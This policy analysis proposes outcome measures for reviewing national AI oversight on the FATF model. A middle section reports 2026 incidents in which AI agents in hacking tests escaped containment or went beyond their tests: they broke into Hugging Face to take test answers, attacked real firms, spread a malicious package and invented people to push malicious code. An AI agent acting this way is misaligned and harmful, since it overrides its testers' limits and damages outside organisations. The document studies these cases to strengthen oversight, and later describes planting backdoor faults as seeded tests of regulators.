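The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. The network's best-practice document (2026) includes advice on running an evaluation, tracking its results and finding errors in it. Assessors could check whether an institute follows this advice, but they would still need a second institute to repeat some of the tests to find out whether the first institute's results are right.

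### Access for governments and private evaluators

UK AISI depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI's refusal can't have covered every new model, because UK AISI published its pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra three days later. Because developers can withdraw access at any time, assessors should look at the models the institute missed as well as those it tested.

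The EU used to have a similar problem. It tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now fine a developer just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. It also needs enough specialists to use this access. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, had 140 staff in the months before its powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

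Companies have meanwhile given private evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

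Readers of these assessments need to know what a company may remove. They still learn that the safeguards failed if the company deletes the exact wording of a successful attack, but they could mistake a serious problem for a minor one if it withholds the failure rate as confidential. A delay can matter just as much, since a warning published after a release comes too late to stop it.

Both arrangements are better evidence about the companies than about any state, because the companies set them up. The companies also chose their evaluators, whereas a country has no say in who assesses it for the FATF. A government would deserve credit if it required such access before a model could be sold, or if its regulator read the full findings and acted on them.

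The supply of evaluators is another concern. METR now works inside both companies, and Anthropic and UK AISI both planned to have it review incidents they had caused in 2026. If METR missed something, few others might be able to notice.

### The agents that went beyond their tests

In these incidents and a similar one at OpenAI, AI agents acted against outside organisations during hacking tests. The incidents are useful for studying oversight because the testers have published fairly detailed accounts of them.

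In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described testing two models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got around the controls, attacked OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were after the answers to the test, which they took from Hugging Face's database.

Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. In four runs, the invented company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, the model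 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before it was removed about an hour later. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one of the institute's agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so this was not an escape.

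| Tester | When the agents acted | Who found out | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The public on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Irregular and the affected organisations from 27 July, and the public on 30 July |
| UK AISI | 25 to 28 July 2026 | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July | GitHub, which hosts the software project, and other affected parties, and the public in August |

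It is less clear when OpenAI should have known. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* reports that the security teams of OpenAI and Hugging Face detected the breach at the same time. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic also informed EU officials about their cases, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026).

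No regulator discovered any of these incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so a regulator that waited for complaints would probably have missed them.

OpenAI's disclosure also helped Anthropic find similar problems. If OpenAI had told only a regulator, in confidence, Anthropic might not have searched its records until much later. Other developers would then have relied on the regulator to warn them, and assessors could check whether it did.

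UK AISI is a special case because it is part of the oversight regime. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour and paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

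This public record of a fault, a pause and a repair is fairly complete, but it is the institute's own account, so assessors would want someone else to confirm that the new controls work. They should probably treat a testing institute as a possible source of harm as well as a safeguard, and ask who supervises it.

### What incident counts can show

UK AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs but treats them as a single incident, so two countries could honestly report 1 and 19 for the same events. Anthropic counts its six runs as three incidents.

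The number of tests also matters. UK AISI and Anthropic had a similar number of problem runs, but these made up about 8% of UK AISI's runs and only about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. This doesn't mean UK AISI was less careful, since it ran a particularly difficult exercise with open internet access and counted attempts that failed. Within that exercise, the rate depended heavily on the model. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

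The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) is meant to make such records comparable. It lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Countries that used it could combine their records more easily, but they would still need to agree on what to count and make sure that someone reports it.

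Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to consequences such as injury, property loss or a violation of rights. By this definition, the break-ins at real companies would probably count, but UK AISI's case might be only a near miss. That case may still be more informative about future risks, because a human reviewer was all that stopped the attack.

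Legal duties to report vary in the same way. The EU AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a limit of 72 hours. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases in which someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophe occurs, so the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify. If assessors compared the number of reports in the EU and California, any difference would partly reflect how each defines an incident.

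Public databases do not depend on legal duties, but they have a different bias. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, relies largely on press coverage and submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor collects news articles. Both are more likely to include a chatbot that insults a celebrity than a dangerous fault inside a company. Their totals can also rise just because journalists become more interested in AI.

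The table shows how reports could rise in an invented country while its AI systems became safer.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share that someone notices and reports | 5% | 20% |
| Reported faults | 50 | 120 |

Faults fell by 40%, but reports of them more than doubled because people got better at noticing and reporting them. A government graded on the number of reports would have scored better if it had not changed its reporting system.

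Similarly, on 22 July 2026 the public knew of only one of these cases, OpenAI's. By 30 July it knew of three more, all from Anthropic, the earliest dating from April. The increase came from a search of old records, not from a sudden change in the models. UK AISI is also reviewing its past tests, so the total may rise again.

A rise can be real, since more people are using agents and the agents are more capable than a year ago. To tell a real rise from one caused by closer searching, assessors would need to know how thoroughly people searched in each period and how many tests or users there were. The Anthropic case is unusual because the company published both the number of runs it reviewed and the number with problems.

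### What the European Commission did

The European Commission's response to the summer's incidents is the first real test of its new powers to enforce the AI Act. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. The powers took effect two days later, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

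Later steps are harder to follow because official statements and press reports overlap. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) covers a first wave of requests in August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report and October speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds a Bloomberg report from December.

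| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August | The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies | Confirmed by a Commission spokesman |
| By mid-October | It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use | Confirmed by Virkkunen, who did not name the companies |
| By mid-October | It found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests | The requests are confirmed, but the reason comes only from Euronews |
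| By early December | It was assessing both companies' replies | Confirmed by a Commission spokesperson |
| December or January | It may open formal investigations of both companies | Reported by Bloomberg from unnamed sources |

As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only requests for information. Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU, but nobody has officially confirmed that either. Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, but the details come from press reports.

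The figure of more than 30 companies could mislead assessors, because sources disagree about what the requests covered. Borak describes them as covering safety, security and training. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a page by a compliance services firm, treats the 30 or so requests as a separate set about copyright. If that is correct, far fewer companies had to answer questions about safety. Assessors would have to read the requests themselves before counting them as evidence of active safety supervision.

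There is also a dispute about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing, so some lawyers think they are outside the Commission's authority, Constantin reports. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The outcome would affect both kinds of grade. If the exemption applies, EU law has a gap, and even an energetic regulator could not punish a developer whose model breaks into a company during a test. If it does not apply, the law is adequate, and assessors could judge how well the Commission uses it. Either way, a scorecard based on the text of the Act would give the Act full credit for a duty to reduce serious risks.

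Four months is too short to judge the Commission's effectiveness. It acted fairly quickly, and the companies answered, which is more than a voluntary system could guarantee. But so far these are outputs. To show an outcome, the Commission would need evidence that its questions or the prospect of a fine led the companies to change how they contain their models.

Assessors will find it difficult to tell whether enforcement caused the changes, because some came before it began. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, ten days before the Commission could enforce the rules. It may have acted out of concern for the victims or its reputation, or because enforcement was about to begin. Later changes would be easier to attribute to enforcement if the Commission asked for a specific repair and then checked that the company had made it.

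## Outcome indicators for an AI oversight regime

Assessors can measure results by counting the repairs that a regulator ordered and then confirmed. The count means little unless they also know how many faults were never repaired, so states would have to agree beforehand on what to count and out of what total. The table lists six draft outcomes with such measures. They were written for this reference, and no government or international body has adopted them. "Highest-risk models" are those above a risk threshold that the participating states would set together.

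| Outcome | Core question | Measures | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorities know which developers and models carry severe risk | How complete is the authorities' picture of the highest-risk models in use? | Models on the authority's register, as a share of the highest-risk models assessors find in use | The register, compared with app stores, cloud catalogues and government purchases |
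| 2. Authorities find dangerous capabilities before release | How much do they learn before the public can use a model? | Dangerous capabilities the authority knew of before release, as a share of all those anyone confirms within a year; planted faults found, as a share of those planted | The testing institute's dated files, later findings by others, and seeded tests |
| 3. Safeguards withstand independent testing | How hard is it to get forbidden help from the models people use? | Models whose safeguards hold against a fixed amount of expert effort, as a share of the highest-risk models in use | National tests, some of them repeated by another country's institute |
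| 4. Authorities learn of incidents and near misses in time | How much goes wrong without their knowledge? | Incidents they learned of, as a share of the estimated total; those they learned of within 15 days of the event, as a share of the same total | Mandatory reports, compared with voluntary and public ones |
| 5. Developers correct failures, and authorities penalise breaches | What happens after someone finds a fault? | Repairs the authority has confirmed, as a share of the serious faults it knows of; breaches that led to a penalty, as a share of those it has established | Case files and repeat tests |
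| 6. Warnings from one country prevent repeats in another | Does the country act on what others have learned? | Foreign warnings the authority passed to everyone exposed within a week, as a share of warnings received; faults that repeat an earlier warning, as a share of all serious faults | Dated warnings and incident records |

### How the draft compares with published proposals

Most published frameworks for comparing countries assess arrangements rather than results. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the laws, institutions, funding and guidance of seven countries and the EU, but states that the scores cover policy on paper and do not estimate whether enforcement works. The OECD.AI Index goes a little further by combining policy actions with visible outputs in areas such as research and infrastructure, as *Governing frontier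 general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) explains. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven features of a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. These features help a government design a system but do not measure whether it detects incidents.

The World Internet Conference's readiness assessment counts official actions, but not as a share of any total. A country reaches the top tier for sharing risk information across borders if it has a sharing agreement that covers AI, has issued a joint notice with a foreign institution and has taken part in a multinational exercise. It could meet all three conditions without ever passing a warning to a developer.

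The closest published measures concern companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much of their own research AI developers hand to AI systems, and whether humans can still oversee it. One metric is the percentage of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight catches. Another is the share of AI-produced work that has defects, broken down by how closely it was checked. Both are proportions, and a review of states could adapt them.

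The draft above does not define a good score, so assessors would have to use their judgment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published figures on its use and oversight of AI in research without proposing a value that would trigger limits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a governance framework that OpenAI proposed, which was much more specific about overriding other laws than about measurement methods and thresholds.

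### Measuring what authorities know and test

Governments would try to improve their figures once their grades depended on them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside checks on developers, describes this as Goodhart's law, in which people optimise for a metric once it becomes a target and neglect the result it is meant to measure. Each measure therefore needs a safeguard against the easiest way to cheat.

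The EU already has the beginnings of a register. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold, according to SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*. But if assessors took the total number of models from this list, a model whose developer never notified the Commission would be missing from both the register and the total, and the register would look complete. The draft therefore has assessors search for models in other places.

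A short register may mean that a country has few high-risk models rather than a weak authority. The easiest way to game the measure is to narrow the definition of high risk to exclude the models that are hardest to track, such as those anyone can download. States could prevent this by setting the definition jointly.

For dangerous capabilities, assessors would need to separate what the authority knew from what the developer knew. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. That danger was found before release, but a country would get credit only if its authority also knew about it by then.

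The share of problems found before release could fall because outside researchers had started looking harder after release, even if the institute's tests were as good as ever. An institute could also raise the share to 100% by calling every model dangerous. Assessors would therefore also have to count false alarms, meaning warnings that a second institute tried and failed to confirm.

Tests of safeguards need a fixed limit on effort, such as 40 hours of expert work. UK AISI eventually broke every system it tested, so without a limit every country would score zero. Testers would also have to agree on what counts as a break. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that one Claude model failed 40% of the time by the usual measure of jailbreaks, but 0% when the researchers counted only answers that could cause real harm. A regulator that relied on the higher figure might penalise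 a model that was safe in practice. The study covered only two models, so the gap may be smaller or reversed in others.

Developers could train a model to resist one published test and leave it weak against everything else. Secret tests that change every year would help prevent this. An institute that wanted good results could also hire poor attackers, which would be easier to detect if another country's institute repeated some of the tests.

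### Measuring incidents, repairs and warnings

Serious AI incidents can go unreported under an oversight law, as happened in California. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and quotes officials who said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An evaluator who relied only on reports required by the law would have missed that summer's incidents. The law was meant to generate evidence for later policy, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement it, urges the state to ensure that the government receives enough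 information on serious incidents.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked for features of reporting rules that cause gaps in reporting. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applied them to ten cases. They found that the EU AI Act and the California law mostly don't require developers to report an incident until it has caused harm. Both laws also assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, for example, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour, but each image alone might be too minor to report.

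Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents that share a cause, as EU rules for banks' computer failures do. They would also require some events to be reported regardless of harm, just as governments must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Their own criteria excluded one near miss, an alleged ricin plot, so near misses are hard to capture even when people try to.

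Near misses matter because they often precede serious incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, which Axios summarised, that it had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. A regulator that had received reports of these signs could have asked about them before the attack.

Deadlines are easy to game if they run from the date a company discovers an incident. Anthropic began telling those affected within days of discovering its break-ins, but the earliest dated from April. A country could meet every deadline even if its developers took months to discover incidents, so the draft measures time from the incident itself.

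Reports are useful mainly if someone acts on them. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when hospitals connect it to standard corrective actions, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). An authority could inflate its repair rate by closing a case as soon as the developer promises a fix, or by reclassifying serious faults as minor. Assessors could guard against both by retesting some models and classifying a random sample of case files themselves.

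Penalties are harder to interpret. A country that issues three fines may have caught all three offenders or three out of a hundred. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The number of breaches the authority has established, which the draft uses as its denominator, is therefore only a second-best measure. An authority could improve its score by not looking for breaches it would have to punish. Random inspections by assessors would give some idea of how many breaches it missed.

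Legal limits on sharing information can prevent warnings from reaching other countries. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California's authorities may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. The state's summary reports must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text of the law at CounselStack. These limits may be sensible, but a regulator abroad might learn too little to find the same fault in a model available in its own country.

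Assessors could easily mistake a successful warning for a failure. OpenAI's disclosure could not have prevented the break-ins it led Anthropic to find, because they had already happened. UK AISI's agents acted four days after the disclosure. That counts as a repeat if the earlier fault is described as "an agent attacks outsiders during a hacking test", but not if it is described as "an agent escapes from a closed test environment", because UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. A government could avoid having almost any incident counted as a repeat by describing each cause narrowly enough, so states would need to agree on categories of cause before the first review.

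### Seeded tests for regulators

In a seeded test, assessors plant a known problem to see whether a system catches it. To assess an AI testing institute, outside specialists could train a fault into some copies of ordinary models, such as dropping safeguards on reading a particular phrase. A cooperating developer would submit these copies through the usual channel, mixed with clean ones. The institute would test them as normal, and the assessors would compare its findings with their list of planted faults.

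Suppose the institute catches 8 of 20 planted faults, or 40%. With such a small sample, the 95% interval (the range of true detection rates reasonably consistent with this result) runs from about 22% to 61%. Another institute that caught 12 of 20 would have an interval of 39% to 78%. The intervals overlap so much that assessors could not say with confidence which institute was better. With 100 faults and 40 catches, the interval would narrow to 31–50%, but someone would have to prepare five times as many faulty models.

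A seeded test can still distinguish institutes that are far apart, even when the number of evaluations suggests the opposite ranking.

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in a year | 200 | 40 |
| Planted faults caught | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Share of known faults found | 20% | 70% |
| 95% interval | 8–42% | 48–85% |

Institute A's annual report would look five times as impressive, but the institute misses most of the faults it looks for, perhaps because it runs the same quick automated test on every model. If it doubled its evaluations to 400 with that test, it would probably still catch about four faults.

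The choice of faults affects the score at least as much as luck does. In the 8-of-20 example, the institute might have caught seven of ten familiar faults but only one of ten new kinds. The 40% average would hide that difference, so assessors should report the two groups separately. They should also publish how many clean models the institute wrongly flagged, since an institute that flagged every model would catch all 20 faults.

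Researchers have tried parts of this in experiments, cited by Chan and colleagues, in which one team hides an objective in a language model and another tries to detect it. Chan and colleagues propose seeded tests of companies' oversight, but rate their feasibility as low to moderate because testers need a safe copy of the company's working environment. They also note that such tests do not measure how often AI systems would misbehave without instructions. A regulator's score likewise measures how well the institute finds faults, but not how many faults real models have.

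The secrecy would be awkward for governments. A minister would have to approve the test without telling the institute's staff when to expect it, and a leak would make the result worthless. The faulty models could also do damage if they escaped, so someone outside the institute would have to check its containment before the test.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Assessors can estimate how many AI incidents go unreported with capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. They can plant faults to check how well an institute tests models, but they cannot stage real accidents to see who reports them. Capture–recapture needs at least two sources that each record some of the incidents. Georgetown University's CSET has proposed three such sources for AI: mandatory reports, voluntary reports and citizen reports.

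Suppose developers report 30 incidents to the regulator in a year, while a public database records 20. Ten incidents are in both. The regulator therefore learned of half the incidents in the database. If it learned of half of all other incidents too, its 30 reports are half of the total:

Estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two sources together contain 40 different incidents, so about 20 went unrecorded. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 58 incidents, with a 95% interval from about 40 to 77.

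All this depends on the sources being independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other. AI incidents probably don't meet this condition, because a dramatic failure attracts journalists and also makes the developer more likely to report it. The table shows what could produce the same figures if the sources are not independent.

| | Conspicuous incidents | Obscure incidents | All |
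|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Reported to the regulator | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| In the public database | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| In both | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The totals again give an estimate of 60, although 90 incidents happened. Assessors would get the right answer by calculating each group separately, because 16 × 10 ÷ 8 is 20 and 14 × 10 ÷ 2 is 70. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several overlapping reporting systems in a similar way and divides the incidents by features such as period or region. But assessors have to know which groups matter, and they can't learn that from the totals alone.

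Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents whose true number of actions was known. In the main test, software that forwards records kept crashing and restarting, so some actions never reached the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

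When Theodoro used only the two activity logs, which had stopped working at the same time, the method's interval was right in only 10 of the 277 runs. The method needed a third source of a different kind, a record of what the agents had changed. In a separate simulation, losses were a fifth higher for actions that this third source could not record. The interval was then right only 19% of the time but was almost as narrow as before, so nothing in the result revealed the error. For AI incidents, reports from developers and from victims would be a better pair than two official reporting forms that both rely on developers' honesty.

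Assessors can also match the records incorrectly. If they recognised only five of the ten shared incidents, their estimate would double to 120. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED. Anyone comparing the two companies' records before OpenAI made that connection might have counted two incidents.

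Assessors could test their estimate of missing incidents before relying on it. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), researchers relabelled a quarter, a half or three-quarters of confirmed animal crashes as ordinary ones, then compared their estimate of the missing crashes with the number they had hidden. Assessors could do the same with incident files. This would expose a method that cannot find incidents the assessors hid themselves, though real gaps may follow a different pattern.

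A government could game the result by encouraging developers to send the regulator reports of incidents already in the public database. The overlap between the two sources would rise, the estimated total number of incidents would fall, and reporting would seem nearly complete. Assessors could reduce this risk by counting only reports that reached the regulator before the incident became public.

### When nothing has gone wrong

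Severe failures are rare, so many countries would have none to report, and that alone would not show that their oversight works. Suppose a country has had 30 comparable releases of highest-risk models and no severe failure. If each release had a 10% chance of a severe failure, the probability of seeing none in 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. That is unlikely but possible, so the true rate could still be about 10%.

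If no trial has failed, a common shortcut for estimating the highest plausible failure rate is to divide three by the number of trials. For 30 releases, that gives 10%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a country would need about 300 releases without a failure, and few countries will have that many before the technology changes.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. If the authorities notice only half of failures, the true rate could be nearly 20%. The releases must also be comparable. A government could reach 300 quickly by counting every minor update, or by including small models that could hardly cause severe harm.

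A clean record has some value because it makes a failure rate of 30% or 40% very implausible. Near misses are more informative because they are more frequent. A country with no severe failures has shown that it can notice problems if it has 12 well-documented near misses, but it has shown very little if it has none.

### An invented country: good rules, uneven results

A hypothetical country passed an AI law two years ago. It has one frontier developer, and its people use many foreign models. The participating states have agreed on six requirements, one for each outcome. Assessors first grade the country's rules on the FATF's technical scale.

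| Requirement | What the law provides | Grade for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Register of highest-risk models | Developers must notify the authority within two weeks | Compliant |
| Testing before release | The testing institute can examine any highest-risk model before anyone sells it | Compliant |
| Independent tests of safeguards | Each highest-risk model needs one every year | Compliant |
| Incident reports | Developers must report within 15 days of discovery, but only if someone suffers injury or serious loss | Partially compliant |
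| Repairs and penalties | The authority can order repairs, stop sales and impose large fines | Compliant |
| Warnings to other countries | The authority can share them, but must give the developer three days to comment | Largely compliant |

Incident reporting falls short because the law leaves out near misses, which is a moderate fault. The three-day wait is a minor fault. Five of the six requirements are satisfactory, so a scorecard based on documents would place the country near the top.

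Before they visit, the assessors arrange a seeded test and ask another country's institute to repeat some of the safeguard tests.

| Outcome | Evidence | Missing evidence | Grade for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge of models | The register had 11 of the 12 highest-risk models that assessors found in use | How many organisations run the twelfth, which anyone can download | Substantial |
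| 2. Dangers found before release | The institute caught 8 of 20 planted faults, and knew of 2 of the 5 dangerous capabilities that others later confirmed | Any test of 3 of the country's 30 releases | Moderate |
| 3. Safeguards | The institute reported that 10 of 12 models held for 40 expert hours; the foreign institute retested 6 of the 10, and 3 held | Repeat tests of the other 4 | Moderate |
| 4. Incidents | The authority received 30 reports, out of an estimated 60 to 90 incidents | Any record of near misses, and the dates of most incidents | Moderate |
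| 5. Repairs and penalties | The authority confirmed repairs of 4 of 25 serious faults, and punished none of 3 established breaches | Whether 15 other repairs that developers reported are real | Low |
| 6. Warnings | The authority passed on 5 of 6 foreign warnings within a week; 1 of the 25 faults repeated an earlier warning | What developers did about 2 of the 5 | Substantial |

The government objects to the second grade, pointing out that its institute ran 140 evaluations in two years and that none of the 30 releases led to a severe failure. The assessors answer that the evaluations missed 12 of the 20 planted faults, including nine of the ten new kinds, and that 30 clean releases are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. They don't rate effectiveness as low, because the institute caught seven of the ten familiar faults and had two of the three weakest models withdrawn from sale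 until their developers repaired them.

On safeguards, half of the retested models failed. If the four models that were not retested failed at the same rate, about five of the 12 models would withstand 40 hours of attack, not ten. The assessors cannot tell whether the national institute's attackers were weaker or the foreign ones were lucky, but either way the country needs major improvements.

The incident grade is the least certain. The estimate of 60 to 90 incidents comes from comparing the 30 reports with a public database, using the figures in the capture–recapture example. The authority therefore learned of between a third and a half of all incidents, and possibly a larger share of the worst ones. Most reports give the date the incident was discovered but not the date it happened, so the assessors cannot calculate the timeliness measure.

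The grade for repairs depends almost entirely on missing evidence. Developers say they repaired 20 of the 25 faults. The institute retested five of these repairs and confirmed four. Developers have therefore corrected between four faults (16%) and 19 (76%), depending on how many of the 15 untested repairs are real. The assessors credit only the four, because the FATF's rule is that the country must prove its results. The FATF also warns its assessors that one weak step in a sequence can cause an outcome to fail. Here the authority finds faults and orders repairs but rarely checks them. Because there are also no penalties, the assessors rate effectiveness as low.

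The country does better on warnings. The only repeated fault was in the twelfth model, which a group of hospitals had downloaded. The authority did not know they used it, so it never sent them the warning. The assessors could lower the grades for both knowledge and warnings, but the FATF tells assessors to give an issue the most weight under the outcome where it matters most. They count it mainly against knowledge of models, and 11 of 12 is still good enough for a substantial grade on warnings.

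The country ends with five satisfactory grades out of six for its rules and two out of six for its results. The most useful recommendation would be an inexpensive one, requiring the institute to retest all 15 reported repairs within six months. It would fit the FATF's format, which normally allows two or three key actions for each outcome and calls for them to be measurable and have dates. If most of the repairs turned out to be real, the grade could rise without any change in the law.

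### Where judgment remains

Even with better measures, assessors would have to judge whether 11 of 12 models deserves a substantial grade, and how many confirmed repairs would have been enough for a moderate one. If states set fixed cut-offs, such as 70% for substantial effectiveness, one more success among 12 models or 20 planted faults can move a country across the line, and governments would soon concentrate on whichever cases were easiest to add. It would probably be better to publish typical ranges for each grade and require assessors to explain any departure from them.

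Assessors also have to decide how severe each fault is, which models are comparable and whether the planted faults resemble real ones. Eight minor repairs matter less than one repair to a model that half the country uses. The FATF tells its assessors not to base a grade on the number of deficiencies, because one large weakness can matter more than several small ones.

Reviewers can at least make some of this disagreement visible. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, has experts rate hundreds of indicators and uses a statistical model to quantify how far they disagree, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes. A review team of five or six people is too small for such a model, but its members could grade each outcome independently before discussing it, then publish the spread of grades along with the final one. In the invented country, they might all choose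 moderate for dangers found before release but split between low and moderate for repairs. Readers would then know that the grade for repairs could easily have been different.

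## Who would carry out an AI review and what a poor grade would cost

A review of AI oversight would need assessors whom governments trust, and governments would need a reason to care about the grades. The FATF borrows its assessors from national authorities, and much of its influence comes from banks that are wary of countries on its public lists. Since 2023, several groups have proposed copying parts of this system for AI, but most of the proposals leave out the grades for results.

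### Proposals that borrow from the FATF

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, borrow the most. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's regulator would license large training runs, AI firms and data centres, and the organization would check that the country had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect this check to include assessing whether the country achieves a defined set of outcomes, and cite the FATF's eleven Immediate Outcomes as the model.

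Participating states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In a stricter version, a country would get its certificate only if it wrote these restrictions into its own law. Punishing another state usually takes political will, but this rule would make punishment the default, so a government would need political will to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could unravel if a few key markets left.

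*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the FATF as one of several models for a body that sets standards. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check who is renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, as banks check their customers. *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes a forum under the G20. *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar's article for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, suggests that the G7's Hiroshima process could expand as the FATF did.

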